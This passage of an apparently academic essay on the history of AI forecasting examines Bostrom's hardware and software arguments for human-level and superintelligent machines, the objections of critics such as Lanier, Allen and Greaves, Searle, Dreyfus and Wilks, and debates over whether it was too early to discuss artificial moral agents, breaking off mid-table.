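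Bostrom took from Moravec an explanation of why AI researchers had used such weak machines for so long. Computing became much cheaper, but research budgets shrank just as fast. In the mid-1960s, military money gave researchers access to $10 million supercomputers. By the early 1980s they were using $100,000 minicomputers, and in the 1990s many worked on personal computers costing a few thousand dollars. Researchers began to benefit from faster chips only when budgets could hardly fall any further.

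Bostrom showed that weak hardware was enough to make the early AI projects fail. Their failure is therefore little evidence of what will happen once adequate hardware is available, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI is impossible because it failed before. But Bostrom went further, writing that "the cause responsible for the stagnation" was no longer present. He had not ruled out other causes that would have made the projects fail even with adequate hardware.

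Bostrom (2014) later changed his explanation, writing in *Superintelligence* that progress had been slow mainly because the technical difficulties were greater than the pioneers foresaw. He included slow processors and small memories among these difficulties, along with a shortage of data, poor ways of handling uncertainty, and programs that broke down when an assumption was slightly wrong.

One of Bostrom's examples shows that faster hardware could have done little for some of the early methods. Suppose a program looks for a proof by trying every sequence of steps, with five choices for each line. It would have to check at most 3,125 sequences to find a five-line proof, but up to 5⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10³⁴, to find one of fifty lines. A computer that matched Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain, and checked one sequence with every operation, would need about 28 billion years to check them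 all, twice the age of the universe.

Bostrom's change of explanation brings him closer to McCarthy's view that AI needed better ideas. This matters for forecasting because no one can predict from hardware trends when those ideas will come.

### The step to superintelligence

The 1998 abstract is about superintelligence, so Bostrom also had to explain why machines would not stop at the human level. Like Good, he expected AIs to help design better AIs. But he thought machines would surpass humans even if nobody improved their software, because faster chips would make the same mind think faster. He used the term "weak superintelligence" for a mind with human abilities but much greater speed.

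Machines could also share what they learned. If one became an outstanding chemist, engineers could copy its program or connection strengths into others, which would then be equally good without any training. Human experts have to teach each new generation from the beginning.

Bostrom had little doubt that people would take this step if they could. Each improvement would make money, armies would want the technology, and he saw no natural place to stop. He expected serious political opposition only when machines approached the human level. Even then, he thought a ban might fail, because some people would want the profits or the power and others would not mind if machines gradually replaced humans.

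### Within fifty years

*When Machines Outsmart Humans* presents a shorter and more careful version of the case. It appeared in the journal *Futures* in 2003, three or four years after Bostrom wrote it. He now argued that human-level machine intelligence might well arrive within fifty years, a lower target than superintelligence and a later deadline than 2033. He divided the problem into input and output, hardware, and software. He dismissed input and output as trivial, since computers could already have cameras, speakers and robot arms.

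Bostrom kept the hardware range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ ops but used a longer doubling time of two years. IBM was then planning a supercomputer called Blue Gene, which it expected to reach 10¹⁵ ops in about 2005. Going from there to 10¹⁷ takes 6.6 doublings, or a little over thirteen years, so he expected computers to reach the upper estimate before 2019.

Bostrom added that the exact numbers hardly mattered, and for a deadline of 2050 he was largely right. Even if matching the brain took a thousand times more computing power than his upper estimate, the date would move only to about 2038. That margin before 2050 depends on Moore's law lasting much longer than the fifteen years he had relied on in 1998.

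The software was again the harder part. Bostrom started from the existence of human brains, which proves that the problem can be solved. One way to solve it was to copy the brain's learning methods and build a machine like a toddler, which people would then have to educate.

The other way was to copy one particular brain. Tiny machines would take apart a frozen brain and record the position of every neuron and synapse, and a computer would run a simulation from this map. This would not require understanding how people think, but it would depend on a form of nanotechnology that did not exist. Bostrom admitted that it sounded like science fiction.

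Bostrom wrote that rigorous predictions about the software were impossible, but that it was reasonable to "take seriously the possibility" that everything necessary would be ready within fifty years. He no longer offered a guess of fifteen years.

Bostrom also argued that people who assume little will change need evidence as much as forecasters do, though usually only the forecasters are expected to supply it. He thought it at least as unwarranted to assume that AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, as to assume the opposite. In his view, anyone who described the world of 2050 and simply left out human-level machines was making a big assumption that might well be false.

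Bostrom was right that sceptics need reasons too, but this argument cannot show how likely human-level AI is. Someone who put the chance at 5 per cent by 2050 could accept the whole argument, because a 5 per cent chance is still too large to dismiss.

Bostrom soon described his claim in stronger terms. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, his reply to five commentators on the paper, he said he had defended the view that people should assign "substantial probability" to machines outsmarting humans within fifty years. His hardware argument was strong enough for such a claim, but his software argument gave it weaker support, since it showed only that there were plausible ways to succeed.

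### The postscripts

Bostrom added four postscripts to the 1998 paper, and in the first three he mostly checked its hardware forecasts. In October 1998 he noted that IBM was due to deliver a machine of 10¹³ ops in 2000, which was on schedule or slightly early. In August 2000 he added the plans for Blue Gene and wrote that hardware seemed to be moving somewhat faster than expected, though software progress was harder to measure.

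Bostrom forecast the growth of computing power very well. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ ops, about a quarter of the speed IBM had planned but enough to pass the lower estimate for the brain within the period he had given. Computing power had doubled about every thirteen months since December 1997, close to the faster of his two rates.

The rest of his 2005 postscript was less encouraging. He reported that general AI had apparently seen no dramatic breakthrough. He also described Blue Brain, a project by IBM and a Swiss research institute to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons in great biological detail. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain this way would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ ops, two hundred times his upper estimate. The true figure may be higher, because scaling the column up to 10¹¹ neurons, his original paper's figure for the brain, gives about 2 ×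 10²⁰ ops.

This showed how much the computing power needed depends on the level of biological detail, and in 2005 nobody knew which level was necessary. It did not refute his estimate, since he had never thought that intelligence required so much detail. He wrote that if Blue Brain succeeded, it would give hard evidence of how much computing power was enough.

In March 2008 Bostrom wrote that, all things considered, he gave superintelligence a less than 50 per cent probability by 2033. He explained that he had deliberately chosen the word "case" in his abstract, and that by outlining the case for a belief he had not meant to deny that there was also a case against it.

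Bostrom's draft of December 1997 already said that he was attempting "to outline the case", which suggests that he did not come up with this explanation only after ten years without a breakthrough. Still, readers could reasonably assume that he believed the case, since he did not mention that he thought it more likely false than true. His new figure, "less than 50 per cent", is also vague, because it covers everything from almost even odds to hardly any chance.

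### The date he did not give

Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of AI predictions, contains an example of this misreading. It lists the 1998 paper with a "predicted arrival" of 2033 and the status "open". The entry quotes Bostrom's abstract with a bracketed addition, "the next [i.e. this] century". Bostrom used the same brackets in his 2008 postscript, where he quoted the abstract to correct this interpretation. Whoever compiled the entry appears to have copied the line from the postscript and left out the correction.

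The entry makes two mistakes. The year 2033 was the end of a period in which superintelligence might arrive at any time, not a predicted arrival date. And by 2008, at least, Bostrom thought the period would more likely end without superintelligence. If it does, the archive will presumably record a failed prediction, even though the outcome he thought more likely will have occurred.

Bostrom also thought hardware equal to the brain was likely by 2025, and he guessed neuroscience would provide the basic principles by 2012. The fastest computers reached his lower estimate on time, but his guess about neuroscience was too optimistic.

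In his later work Bostrom generally avoided predicting dates himself. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) discussed what would follow "if and when" AI matched the human mind in general reasoning. In *Superintelligence*, he thought a big breakthrough in AI this century was somewhat likely but not certain. He also distanced himself from the method of his first paper, writing that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously did not need to rely on "curve-fitting exercises".

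Bostrom later criticised other forecasters' dates. He observed that since the 1940s they had often placed intelligent machines about twenty years away, and that the expected date had receded by one year every year. He called two decades "a sweet spot" for predictions of radical change, because it is near enough to attract attention and far enough away for several unknown breakthroughs to happen. It may also be about as long as the forecaster's career has left. He added that a technology that would reshape the world in less than fifteen years probably already existed as a laboratory prototype. His own 1998 estimate had allowed fifteen years for neuroscience to work out principles that were then unknown.

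When Bostrom gave an opinion on timing, he mostly argued for more uncertainty. The typical expert in the surveys he cited put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2075 at 90 per cent, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Bostrom thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would still not exist by then, or even by 2100. He drew only what he called a "weak conclusion" that they had "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by the middle of the century, and some chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later. He was more confident than the experts that superintelligence would follow human-level machines, and he expected a shorter delay between the two.

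It is hard to tell whether Bostrom's view of the timing changed much between 1998 and 2014. Everything he published is consistent with his having believed throughout that superintelligence was less likely than not by 2033 and that human-level machines were a serious possibility by 2050. He certainly came to rely less on hardware trends and took more care to say how uncertain he was.

Despite Bostrom's caution, critics continued to misread him. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage (2015) complained that newspaper columnists kept trying to refute people who shared Bostrom's concerns by pointing to the limits of existing AI. Brundage wrote that they had missed Bostrom's argument, which was that making such machines safe was difficult enough to justify starting work even if the machines were decades or more away.

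Bostrom had made a similar complaint in September 2014. He wrote that some reviewers seemed to believe only two opinions were possible, either that machines would never live up to the hype or that true AI was just around the corner. He said he had no strong opinion about how long it would take. A 50 per cent chance of human-level machines by 2050 did not seem "entirely crazy" to him, but he thought they could come much sooner or very much later.

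## Objections to the forecasts

*Futures* printed Bostrom's article on human-level machines with commentaries by five other writers, and Bostrom replied in the next issue. He restated his case as three claims: machines have a substantial chance of outsmarting humans within fifty years, the consequences would be immense, and people should therefore take the possibility seriously.

A critic who rejects the first claim may think that such machines will not come soon, or that they will never come. A critic who says "not soon" has to show that a great deal of work remains, while one who says "never" has to explain why no amount of work could succeed. Most of the critics discussed here argued only for "not soon", though several wrote as scornfully as if they meant "never".

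### Five commentators in Futures

Only two of the five, Ellen Jenkins and Jerry Ravetz, disputed the date. Jenkins agreed that the subject deserved attention, but she thought Bostrom had confused progress on AI's immediate goals with progress towards autonomous, hyper-intelligent beings. Her warning is fair, because a better chess program may not bring anyone closer to a general mind. Bostrom replied that he knew most AI research had modest goals and that his argument did not assume otherwise. He was right, since he relied on hardware trends and neuroscience. But he did not discuss the fact that a goal will probably take longer to reach if few people are working towards it.

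Jenkins also pointed out that many AI researchers doubted whether fully autonomous and conscious machines were possible. Bostrom replied that many others thought such machines were possible, and that he had made no claim about consciousness.

She was most surprised by Bostrom's view that cameras and robot limbs had already solved the problem of connecting a computer to the world. She thought this equated signals with human experience, which also depends on culture, social life and emotion. Bostrom denied this and, as in his 1997 draft, pointed to people with severe sensory disabilities, who can develop normal mental abilities through channels much narrower than a computer's.

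This is a good answer about the quantity of information, but Jenkins was mainly concerned with human drives, emotions and a family upbringing, which a child born deaf and blind still has. Bostrom dealt with emotion separately, saying that a machine copied from the brain would have whatever emotional processing it needed to function at a human level. That leaves Jenkins's objection unanswered for machines built in other ways.

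Ravetz thought that anyone who knew how often computer systems malfunction would soon lose their "fantasies about those Turing machines just getting smarter and smarter". Bostrom replied that this applied at most to classical AI, in which programmers write the rules by hand. Brains have unreliable and rather haphazardly arranged parts, yet they work well in a wide range of circumstances, and a machine modelled on them could tolerate errors in the same way. Although the brain shows that complex systems need not be fragile, this leaves open whether engineers could build such a system within fifty years.

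Though partly dismissive, Ravetz called the article a useful warning that would help people to outline "the lines of struggle" without delay. Bostrom wanted to avoid polarising the debate and preferred that people first consider the subject with open minds.

Steve Fuller, a sociologist, accepted Bostrom's date for human-level machines but disputed their importance. He accused Bostrom of a fallacy common among futurologists, the belief that elites lead history. Fuller thought history depends on what a critical mass of reasonably well-off people know and can use, so he wanted reasons to expect that ordinary middle-class people would have access to these machines. Bostrom had already given one reason, which was that copying an artificial mind would cost almost nothing apart from the hardware. He now added that even a few such machines could have large effects, for example by designing molecular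 assemblers, hypothetical devices that would copy themselves and manufacture almost anything. Nuclear weapons are a less speculative example of a technology that changed history without being available to ordinary people.

Fuller returned to the subject in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies about Bostrom's later work. He complained that Bostrom treated risk only as a threat and overlooked the benefits of preparing for disaster, such as the internet, which Cold War planning helped to produce. He also thought Bostrom underestimated people's ability to adapt and ignored the possibility that humans and machines would merge. He no longer made access the main issue, and he still did not argue that superintelligence was impossible.

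Rakesh Kapoor objected that human-level machines were undesirable. He called AI "value-less and soul-less" and asked whether it would help the 1.2 billion people living on less than a dollar a day, or do anything about climate change and war. Bostrom answered that even slight help with one of these problems could be hugely valuable. He conceded that the machines would bring considerable risks and left open whether they would make the world safer or more dangerous overall. Kapoor's objection does not bear on when such machines might arrive, and people who fear them have more reason to want a forecast.

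The fifth commentator, Graham Molitor, accepted Bostrom's main claims but pointed out that some supercomputers were faster than the one Bostrom had called the most powerful. Bostrom explained that he had written the article in 1999 and that computing power had kept growing since, in line with Moore's law.

The symposium did little to weaken the forecast. In the passages Bostrom quotes, neither Jenkins nor Ravetz names an obstacle that would last fifty years, though Bostrom, as their opponent, may not have chosen their best passages.

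### Lanier on software

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, had already developed Ravetz's objection in much more detail. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism", including the belief that Moore's law would improve the quality of computer systems as well as their speed. He did not dispute the hardware forecasts, and thought that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years. But programmers did not seem able to write much better software as computers got faster, which he called the "Great Shame of computer science".

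Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. Ten years earlier it had taken about an hour, but now it had to run overnight on a far faster machine. One reason is that the work often grows faster than the size of the problem. If the work grows with the square of the amount of data, a hundred times as much data means 10,000 times as much work, so a computer a hundred times faster will take a hundred times as long. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates. The capacity of Lanier's hard disk had grown faster than the speed of the connection to it, so data had to wait to be transferred.

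He also blamed old code, which accumulates as programs grow and has to work with newer code that other people wrote for other purposes. In his view, software is brittle because it "breaks before it bends", and a small incompatibility can stop an entire program.

Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped to avoid these problems by letting a program improve itself. They imagined a neural network that grew until it could rewrite its own operating system. Lanier objected that in every known example, the part of a system that can change quickly cannot change much. Germs, for example, soon become resistant to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He presented this as a possible limit, without claiming to have proved it for software.

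Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, invited Lanier to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He argued that programs still felt slow because users kept asking them to do more. He also cited complex software that rarely failed, such as the programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in intensive care. In 1985, a $5,000 speech recognition program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. By 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and needed five minutes. Some of this impressive gain came from faster computers, so it does not show how much the software itself had improved.

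Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every year. At those rates, after thirty years programmers would be 32 times as productive and computing would be about a billion times cheaper. Kurzweil gave the figures to show that software was also improving exponentially, but they also support Lanier's complaint that it was falling further behind hardware.

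Kurzweil's dates allowed for software to lag behind hardware. In *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Lanier on Edge, he corrects Lanier's account of the dates, saying he expected $1,000 of computing to match the brain by 2020 but the software to take until around 2030.

Kurzweil's best answer was that nobody would write this software line by line. He worked on pattern recognition, where programs such as neural networks organise themselves in response to data. These programs can behave in complex ways their designers did not specify, without the brittleness of explicit rules. Later experience mostly supports him. Neural networks became much more capable as companies trained larger ones on more data, which is hard to reconcile with a general law that software gets worse as it grows. However, Lanier had said only that Moore's law would not be enough "without additional unforeseen intellectual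 achievements", and researchers also found better network designs and training methods.

Kurzweil thought Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people absorbed in today's difficulties to miss the long-term trend. He recalled that in 1985 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, so a plan to finish it in fifteen years seemed absurd to them. But if output doubles every year, the whole job takes about fourteen years. The arithmetic is right, but the biochemists knew how much of the genome was left and could transcribe it the same way, whereas nobody knew how much work remained before a machine could think like a person.

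In a postscript, Lanier asked whether Kurzweil's exponential trends predicted anything or only connected milestones that he had chosen to fit. Kurzweil replied that the trends became clearer as he added more data, and asked whether any calculating device from 1901 could compete with those of 2001. The reply missed Lanier's point. Lanier had never denied that computers were improving, but he doubted that fundamental intellectual achievements were speeding up as well, and the price of computing cannot show whether they were.

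Lanier also objected to the Turing test on the grounds that a machine could pass because people had lowered themselves to its level. He expected a program to win the annual contest in the coming years. His everyday example of this lowering was people who borrow money they do not need because a credit-rating program will reward them for it. The short Turing tests give him some support, since interrogators took even ELIZA for the human in nearly a quarter of its games. But low standards cannot explain why they chose GPT-4.5 about three times as often as ELIZA.

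### The complexity brake

Lanier doubted that programmers could write the software. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, in their 2011 MIT Technology Review article *The Singularity Isn't Near*, doubted that scientists could learn enough about the brain to show them how. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that people could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, finding a way to duplicate brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, because it would require scientific progress to accelerate massively.

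Some sceptics expected science to meet what they called a "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their explanation that the more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, and so understanding it is "getting harder as we learn more". Kurzweil had assumed that each discovery would make the next one easier. If each discovery also reveals more that needs explaining, faster research may not bring the goal much closer.

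In a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves supposed that a singularity of this kind "might one day occur" but thought it was very far off. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson held a similar view. In *The Singularity Is Far*, which he wrote after reading Kurzweil's 2005 book, he accepted that people might build superintelligent AIs within a century, but considered this less likely than commonly supposed and no excuse for neglecting war, poverty or disease.

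In *Kurzweil responds*, published a week after Allen's article, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had borrowed the title of *The Singularity Is Near* but apparently hadn't read it. Allen cited only an essay from 2001. Kurzweil added that people had been raising the end of Moore's law and the slow progress of software as objections since his 1999 book. This does little to answer the complexity brake, because an old objection can still be correct.

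Kurzweil's earlier argument that most of the brain's wiring comes from growth and learning was a better answer. If so, engineers may not need to copy all the variation that Allen and Greaves described. Kurzweil reported that by 2001 the researcher Lloyd Watts had modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. These models let a speech recognition system pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier systems had failed to do. This was progress, though hearing is far from abstract reasoning. Kurzweil called it "conservative" to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, by about 2031.

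Others replied that engineers might not need to understand the brain. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. This is partly true, but someone still has to decide which details to include in the simulation. Bostrom's estimates of the necessary computing power varied by a factor of a thousand, depending on the method and how much optimisation he assumed.

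Allen and Greaves's argument is weakest on the third route, creating something equivalent to a brain from scratch. Companies have built today's language models without a detailed theory of how the brain works, so slow progress in neuroscience did not stop them. If the same approach leads to human-level AI before 2045, Allen and Greaves will have been wrong about the date, even if they were right that neuroscience would progress slowly.

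### Understanding and skill

The philosopher John Searle came closest to arguing that human-level artificial agents would never be built. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the man follows the rules to write answers as good as a native speaker's, though he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer likewise manipulates symbols by rule without understanding what they mean.

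In a mailing-list post, Angelica (2001) quotes Kurzweil's reply that Searle's Chinese room argument would apply equally to the human brain. No single neuron understands Chinese any more than the man in the room does, so by the same reasoning a Chinese speaker would understand nothing. Searle's defenders can answer that brains do not work by following a rulebook, and that understanding depends on their biology. But then the argument shows only that running a program is not enough for understanding. It does not rule out a machine that understands, and Searle himself regarded the brain as a kind of machine.

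Even if Searle was right, his argument hardly affects these forecasts. The man in the room answers every question correctly. A computer that did the same for law, physics and business would count as human-level machine intelligence by the definition used here, whether or not it understood anything. His argument would matter a great deal for Moor's full ethical agents, which need consciousness and thoughts about things.

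Whether running a program is enough for understanding also matters for another of Kurzweil's predictions, that people would download their minds onto computers within a few decades and continue to exist as software. If it is not enough, the result might be a convincing imitation of a person with no inner life. The prediction came first on Searle's list of the theses he found most striking in Kurzweil's 1999 book. After Searle reviewed the book, the two argued in the New York Review of Books over whether the review had caricatured it.

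Kurzweil agreed with Lanier that subjective experience is real and important, and he did not think science could settle whether computers have it. He wrote that no device could detect it unless philosophical assumptions were built in. Lanier chose not to extend his empathy for people to computers, and he admitted that this choice ultimately rested on faith.

Another philosopher, Hubert Dreyfus, questioned whether programs could perform as well as people. He argued that experts do not usually follow rules. A practised driver sees what to do from long physical experience, which nobody can fully write down for a computer. This was a strong objection to the AI of his day, which relied mostly on written rules. Wilks (2019), though dismissive of Bostrom in the lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, says there that Dreyfus did the subject a great deal of good.

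But according to Wilks, Dreyfus said AI could succeed if it produced entities that grow up and learn values as people do. Bostrom's preferred plan in 1998, a machine that people would bring up like a child, came close to meeting this condition. On this point the two disagreed mainly about how hard such a machine would be to build.

Language models have since posed another challenge to Dreyfus's argument. They learned from text, without growing up or having a body, and in the short Turing tests questions about human experience did little to expose them. This suggests that machines can do more without a body than Dreyfus thought, though it does not show that a machine can learn a manual skill, such as plumbing, by reading about it.

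### Superintelligence as a hypothesis

Some critics thought that the forecasters were claiming knowledge that nobody could have. *The error of futurism*, published in a computing journal in December 2003, makes this a moral objection. It describes a "future event" as only an unrealised possibility until it happens, and adds that "it can hardly be moral to claim to know what we cannot know". It accepts the past as a guide to action, but argues that prediction should play a much smaller part in computer ethics. The objection is reasonable against a confident date such as Kurzweil's 2029, but has less force against Bostrom, who admitted that he could not make rigorous predictions about the software.

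Yorick Wilks, who spent his career working on computers and language, made a similar complaint in *Will There Be Superintelligence and Would It Hate Us?* (2017). He called superintelligence an "unsubstantiated hypothesis" that belonged more to science fiction than to AI, and saw no reason to expect AI to do harm on the civilisation-ending scale that Bostrom "so confidently predicts". Bostrom was not at all confident about when superintelligence would come, but he did argue that it could easily end in disaster.

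Wilks restated his case in the 2019 lecture, beginning with speed. He argued that calculators have been very fast for decades and nobody thinks them intelligent. He attributed progress in AI to better theories and algorithms and greater computing capacity, and said that the recent success of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) had not depended on processor speed as such. He was right that speed alone does not produce intelligence. But Bostrom and Moravec had predicted this growth in capacity, since they estimated the total operations a computer performs each second, including those of many processors working in parallel.

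Wilks also attacked an equation in *Superintelligence*:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Here *I* is a system's intelligence, *O* is the "optimization power" that people or machines apply to improving it, and *R* is its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Wilks dismissed the equation as decorative mathematics that looked suspiciously like Ohm's law. He was right that no one can calculate a date from it, since nobody knows how to measure *O* or *R*.

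The equation still helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that a machine does all the work of improving itself, so that *O* = *cI* for some constant *c*. If *R* stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially, as Good expected. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, intelligence grows only linearly. If *R* rises faster than that, progress slows, much as Allen and Greaves expected it to in brain science. Bostrom had acknowledged this possibility in his original article, where he wrote that AI research might reach diminishing returns once people had picked the "low-hanging fruits", and that there seemed to be no clear way to predict whether it would.

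Wilks made a stronger argument about Watson, an IBM program that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. According to Wilks, Bostrom had suggested that such a system would be at least weakly superintelligent if it were given the contents of the Library of Congress. Wilks pointed out that Watson ran on shallow techniques from the 1990s and won largely because it could press the button faster than its human opponents. It did not understand the texts it searched, and researchers still disagreed about how a computer should represent their meaning. Wilks considered this the real problem and thought that more text alone would not solve it. He was speaking in May 2019, before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use.

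The rest of Wilks's lecture is mostly about danger. He asked why a superintelligence should be hostile to people, when most religions have taught humans to worship their creator. Fuller, also a critic, described Bostrom's view more accurately in his essay for the IEET. In that view, the machine might be ruthless with people who got in the way of its objectives, but it would not rebel out of hatred. Wilks's better question was why those objectives should never change. He noted that evolution produced creatures whose goals can adapt, and thought that fixed goals would be close to a death sentence for any living thing.

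Wilks concluded that superintelligence was "highly unlikely to come about in the way Bostrom imagines". This claim is narrower than his 2017 criticism and leaves open that superintelligence could come about in some other way. He did not find ordinary AI reassuring either, and quoted Edward Geist's warning that AI could cause mass unemployment or upset the balance between military powers without being smarter than anyone.

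## The view that artificial moral agents were too early to discuss

Most of the sceptics in the last section disputed when or whether human-level machines would arrive. Some roboticists and ethicists instead thought it was too early to ask whether a robot might be a moral agent, a view they could hold even if they accepted that intelligent robots were coming.

The view that it was too early to discuss artificial moral agents (AMAs) is about timing. People easily confuse it with the claim that nobody can build an AMA, or that nobody should, but these views can support different conclusions. Someone who thinks AMAs are undesirable, for instance, has a good reason to discuss them before anyone has built one.

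### A ten-year limit

In 2005 EURON, the European Robotics Research Network, funded a project to map the ethical problems of robotics. Its participants met in Genoa for almost a week in early 2006, and more than 50 people from the sciences and humanities contributed to the result. Gianmarco Veruggio, who coordinated the project, had coined the word "roboethics" in 2002.

The *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) covered about ten years, the period over which its contributors thought they could reasonably foresee developments from the robotics of the day. They therefore considered it "premature" to examine consciousness, free will, emotions or a sense of dignity in robots, and only hinted at these subjects. They also left out whether people should avoid treating robots as slaves and whether robots might deserve the same rights and respect as human workers. For the same reasons, they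 studied the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, and set aside the "artificial ethics" of the robots themselves.

Postponing consciousness and free will more or less postpones full moral agency too. Moor thought full moral agency required both, and so did the philosopher Kenneth Himma, according to Tolmeijer and colleagues in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020).

The contributors had more pressing subjects, such as terrorism, implants in the human body, and the use of military robots against people who have none. They also thought that unless roboethics first became established in society, the conditions for building ethics into a robot's control system would be missing. This is sensible, since engineers can hardly program values they have never thought about. But it is only a reason to take up the human questions first, and with more than 50 contributors there were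 enough people to work on artificial moral agents as well.

They acknowledged that robots might one day be moral entities as much as human beings are, "if not more". They listed opinions ranging from the view that robots are only machines to the writer J. Storrs Hall's expectation of a new species that would surpass people morally as well as intellectually.

They themselves forecast in the introduction that, in the twenty-first century, humanity would coexist with "the first alien intelligence we have ever come into contact with", meaning robots. Later they predicted that "in a few years" people would live alongside robots with self-knowledge and autonomy, though only in the engineering sense. They warned that such robots would sometimes behave in ways their designers could not predict.

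A forecast for the century is consistent with a study of only the next decade, but the ten-year limit fits less well with the project's purpose. Veruggio wanted a debate about the ethics of robots before "grievous events" forced one on the profession, as he thought had happened in nuclear physics. A study that covers only the next ten years cannot prepare anyone for an event that might come in thirty, unless somebody keeps extending it. EURON's technical roadmap for robotics research covered twenty years, twice as long as the ethical one.

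The contributors called their work a first release and expected others to correct it. But that December, in the journal article *Roboethics*, Veruggio and Operto (2006) repeated both the ten-year limit, which ended in 2016, and the forecast of an alien intelligence almost word for word, so they evidently saw no tension between the two.

### Driverless trains

*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) appeared in the same month as the Roadmap. Allen, Wallach and Smit thought it was not too soon to discuss moral decision-making in machines, because machines were already making decisions that could affect people's lives.

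Allen and his co-authors used the driverless train as their main example. Such trains were then common at airports and had begun to run on city networks such as the Copenhagen Metro. The example adapted a puzzle that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In their version, an out-of-control train is approaching a fork, with five railway workers on one track and a child on the other. A human driver would have to choose between them. A computer in charge of the train will also send it one way or the other, even if nobody has given it any means of taking the people into account. Allen and his co-authors called the trains of 2006 "ethically oblivious", and expected such dilemmas to become more likely as rail networks became more complex.

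Their other example was a real event. Colin Allen drove from Texas to California and did not use one of his credit cards until he was near the Pacific. The card company's computer flagged a purchase almost 2,000 miles from his home as suspicious, and the petrol pump rejected the card. He had to phone a human employee to get the block removed. Little was at stake, but the authors asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

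They argued that engineers could not solve this problem by anticipating every case. Hundreds of people work on a complex machine, often in separate companies, and perhaps nobody understands how all the parts will behave together in a new situation. The machine itself must therefore be able to assess whether its options are ethically acceptable.

Allen, Wallach and Smit's case for discussing artificial moral agents did not depend on a forecast of human-level AI. They wrote that they were "not futurists" and did not know whether the apparent barriers to AI were real. They mentioned Kurzweil's and Moravec's expectation of sentient machines, but disagreed among themselves about whether a computer could have a mind. They deferred the question of whether a machine could be genuinely moral and asked only how to make one act as if it were.

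Allen and his co-authors were thus closer to the Roadmap than their opening question suggests, because both set aside consciousness and free will. They disagreed with it about whether engineers should start giving machines some ability to weigh ethical considerations. In Moor's terms, they wanted explicit ethical agents and left full ethical agents for later.

The trains are not a very strong example, because a railway can fence its tracks and fit better brakes. If a dilemma remains, its engineers can build in a rule in advance for what the train should do, which would make the train an implicit ethical agent at most. The credit card example shows more clearly that automated decisions can go wrong in unforeseen ways, but in that case a person fixed the mistake over the telephone. Allen and colleagues accepted that if artificial moral agents turned out to have clear limits, people would need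 to intervene more in machines' decisions. It is odd, then, that they also called the design of such agents "necessary and inevitable".

### Mars and the argument from lead time

In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil machines with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He was talking about dangerous AI in general, but the comparison applies equally well to moral agents. Nobody lives on Mars, so overpopulation there is a remote problem, and anyone who worked on it now would have nothing to study.

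Muehlhauser's *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (2015) lists his own answer to Ng under two topics, timelines and "malevolence confusion". The second presumably refers to the mistake Wilks also made, of thinking that people fear machines because they expect them to turn hostile.

Early worries about technology have a mixed record, so the timing of a worry is weak evidence of whether it was foolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists fears that trains were too fast for the soul and that telephones would destroy personal communication. It also lists the worry that cars would kill children and transform the landscape, which proved right and important.

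Ng's comparison also leaves out the time that preparation takes. A town that expects a flood in thirty years and needs twenty-five to build a barrier must start within five. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a prominent defender of this argument, titled a 2019 essay *It's not too soon to be wary of AI*. Erica Neely made a similar point in Poulsen, Byford and colleagues' *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), to which eight machine ethicists and commentators contributed separately. She accepted that a true artificial intelligence was some distance away but thought it imprudent to wait until then to consider the ethical questions.

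To see what the argument depends on, suppose somebody in 2006 had to decide when to start research on making intelligent machines behave morally. The figures are only illustrative.

- Assumption A: the research takes 25 years, whenever it begins.
- Assumption B: the machines have a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050.
- Assumption C: from 2030 the chance rises by two percentage points a year, and it continues at that rate just after 2050.
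- Assumption D: the research does not change the date when the machines arrive.

If the research starts in 2006, it finishes in 2031, and the chance that the machines arrive first is 10 + 2 = 12 per cent. If it starts in 2026, it finishes in 2051, and the chance is 50 + 2 = 52 per cent. Waiting twenty years adds 40 percentage points to the risk, even though the machines are no more likely than not to arrive before 2050. Keeping the risk to 10 per cent would require finishing by 2030 and therefore starting by 2005, a year before the Roadmap.

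Assumption A is the one a defender of the "too early" view should reject. Researchers in 2006 did not know what kind of machine they would have to make moral, so some of their work might have been useless. The table shows what happens if a year of research before 2026 achieves less than a year of research afterwards.

| Start | Value of a year's work before 2026 | Finish | Chance that the machines arrive first |
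|---|---|---|---|
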